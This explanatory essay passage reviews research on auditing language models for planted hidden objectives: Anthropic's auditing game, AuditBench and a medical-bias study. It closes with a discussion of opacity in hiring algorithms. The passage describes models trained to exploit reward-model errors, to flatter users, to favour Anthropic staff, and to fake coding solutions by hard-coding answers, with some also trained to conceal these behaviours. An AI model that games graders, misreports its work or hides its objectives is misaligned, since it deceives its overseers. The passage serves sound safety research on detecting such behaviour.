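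The researchers used a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models (automatic graders that imitate human judgement) supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on invented documents about these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began to exploit the other five, and even new ones described only in a prompt. This suggests that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned reward models favour. The researchers also trained it to hide this tendency.

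Four teams, who knew none of this, then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to identify the cause of the odd behaviour and more than 90% of the 52 mistakes.

| Team | What it could use | Found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internals and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Internals and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Internals and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
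| 4 | Conversations with the model | No | More than 70 |

The fourth team found fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, for example when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But without the training data it could not rule out simpler explanations, such as that the developers had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) says that access to the training data "proved crucial". About one document in 10,000 discussed the invented mistakes, and all three successful teams found some of these documents. The first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of these features led directly to the documents. The researchers later found that searching the data for text similar to that sentence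 would have worked just as well.

The third team was allowed to examine the model's internals but never did. It made the model begin its answers with a phrase about what it should remember not to mention, and noticed that the continuations referred to reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when another search, for a pair of invented names, found one of the documents.

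The third team diagnosed the model from outside, because knowing the training data does not require knowing the model's internals. The fourth team failed, but it had much less information. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from only four teams. The fourth team could in principle have succeeded, because the model would list all 52 mistakes if asked about the right invented study.

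Inspecting the internals did provide one kind of evidence that searching the training data could not. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a search for similar recipes found only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward models' mistakes, and the researchers showed, by switching these features on and off, that they helped cause the chocolate to appear. Hallie would need this kind of evidence about why the model did something to establish a match in reasons.

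### Fifty-six models with something to find

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, using four combinations of training methods for each behaviour. The behaviours included flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic.

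They also trained the models not to confess. Before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it confessed on about half of the test prompts, according to an earlier summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. After the stronger of two kinds of concealment training, they confessed about 2% of the time.

The agent could always chat with a model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

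| Extra tool | Works from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue pieces of raw text | Outside | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | Outside | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | Outside | 51.6% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

The three best tools overall worked without access to the model's internals. Each used a second model to generate many varied prompts, and without that second model the same techniques did no better than chatting. Having the model write the user's messages was especially good at exposing its favouritism towards Anthropic. The model invented users who said they worked there, which led the agent to compare how it treated people from different companies. None of the tools that inspected the internals helped expose that behaviour.

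On the models that were easiest to audit, tools for inspecting the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The agent used the evidence badly, which was part of the problem. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Its internal features pointed to programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same tools.

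The outside tools also have limits. Someone who can only type into a chat window can't control how the model's answer begins or make it write the user's side of the conversation, so Hallie might not be able to use any of the three. The best tool failed in 42% of runs, even with the ten guesses. On the hardest type of model, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace reported a similar exercise in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, using biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up. They trained models to give women a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, or to recommend low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models, and did best on the racial bias and worst on the age bias. All three tools that worked on the models' internals helped with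 the racial bias, but one, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty, made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Without access to the internals, the auditor did better when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias more often. Written reasoning can therefore still be useful, at least in small models that nobody has trained to hide anything.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

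Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the right answer when they grade an audit, but planting a behaviour may make it easier to find. Training a model on one narrow subject can leave obvious traces in its internals, and in Anthropic's game a small set of documents described the flaw explicitly. If Hallie's filter learned from thousands of past hiring decisions to penalise career breaks, there may be no document that mentions the penalty and no single record that looks suspicious.

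In another respect, the planted behaviours may be unrealistically hard to find, because researchers trained many of the models to conceal them, whereas nobody had trained the health algorithm to hide its bias.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also changes what an audit finds. Wang, Bau and Wallace compared models that had been trained in different ways to show the same behaviour. In one older collection of models, the behaviour was easier to detect in the internals of those that had kept more of their general abilities. Among the gender-biased models, however, the bias was harder to detect in those that had stayed better at ordinary conversation. So no simple correction would turn a success rate on planted behaviours into one for natural behaviours.

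### Human minds are opaque too

Some philosophers think that asking to look inside algorithms applies a double standard, a worry that John Zerilli and colleagues raised in 2019. We let managers hire people without scanning their brains, and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that position had mattered. If we accept human decisions based on track records and plausible reasons, perhaps we should accept algorithmic ones on the same terms. Huang and Grote list Karlan and a co-author among the critics who deny that there is a right to explanation.

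The usual reply is that people can be questioned and held responsible. When Hallie asked her assistant about the shortlist, she learned what was wrong from the answer about the "right kind of people". Even an inaccurate answer can be useful, because the person who gives it can be held to it. If a manager says she rejected someone for having less than three years' experience and then hires an applicant with two, she can be asked why.

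This reply justifies asking somebody for reasons, but not necessarily asking the algorithm. Hallie's company can state the standards it hires by and answer for a filter that breaks them, just as it would answer for an assistant. Hallie can also test the filter by submitting the same résumé a hundred times with and without a career break, whereas an assistant would soon notice. So it seems reasonable to give more weight to reasons when judging people and to experiments when judging algorithms.

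The filter should arguably also meet a higher overall standard than a human manager. An applicant whom one biased manager rejects can apply to another company, but if a hundred companies have bought the same filter, she may meet the same bias at every one.
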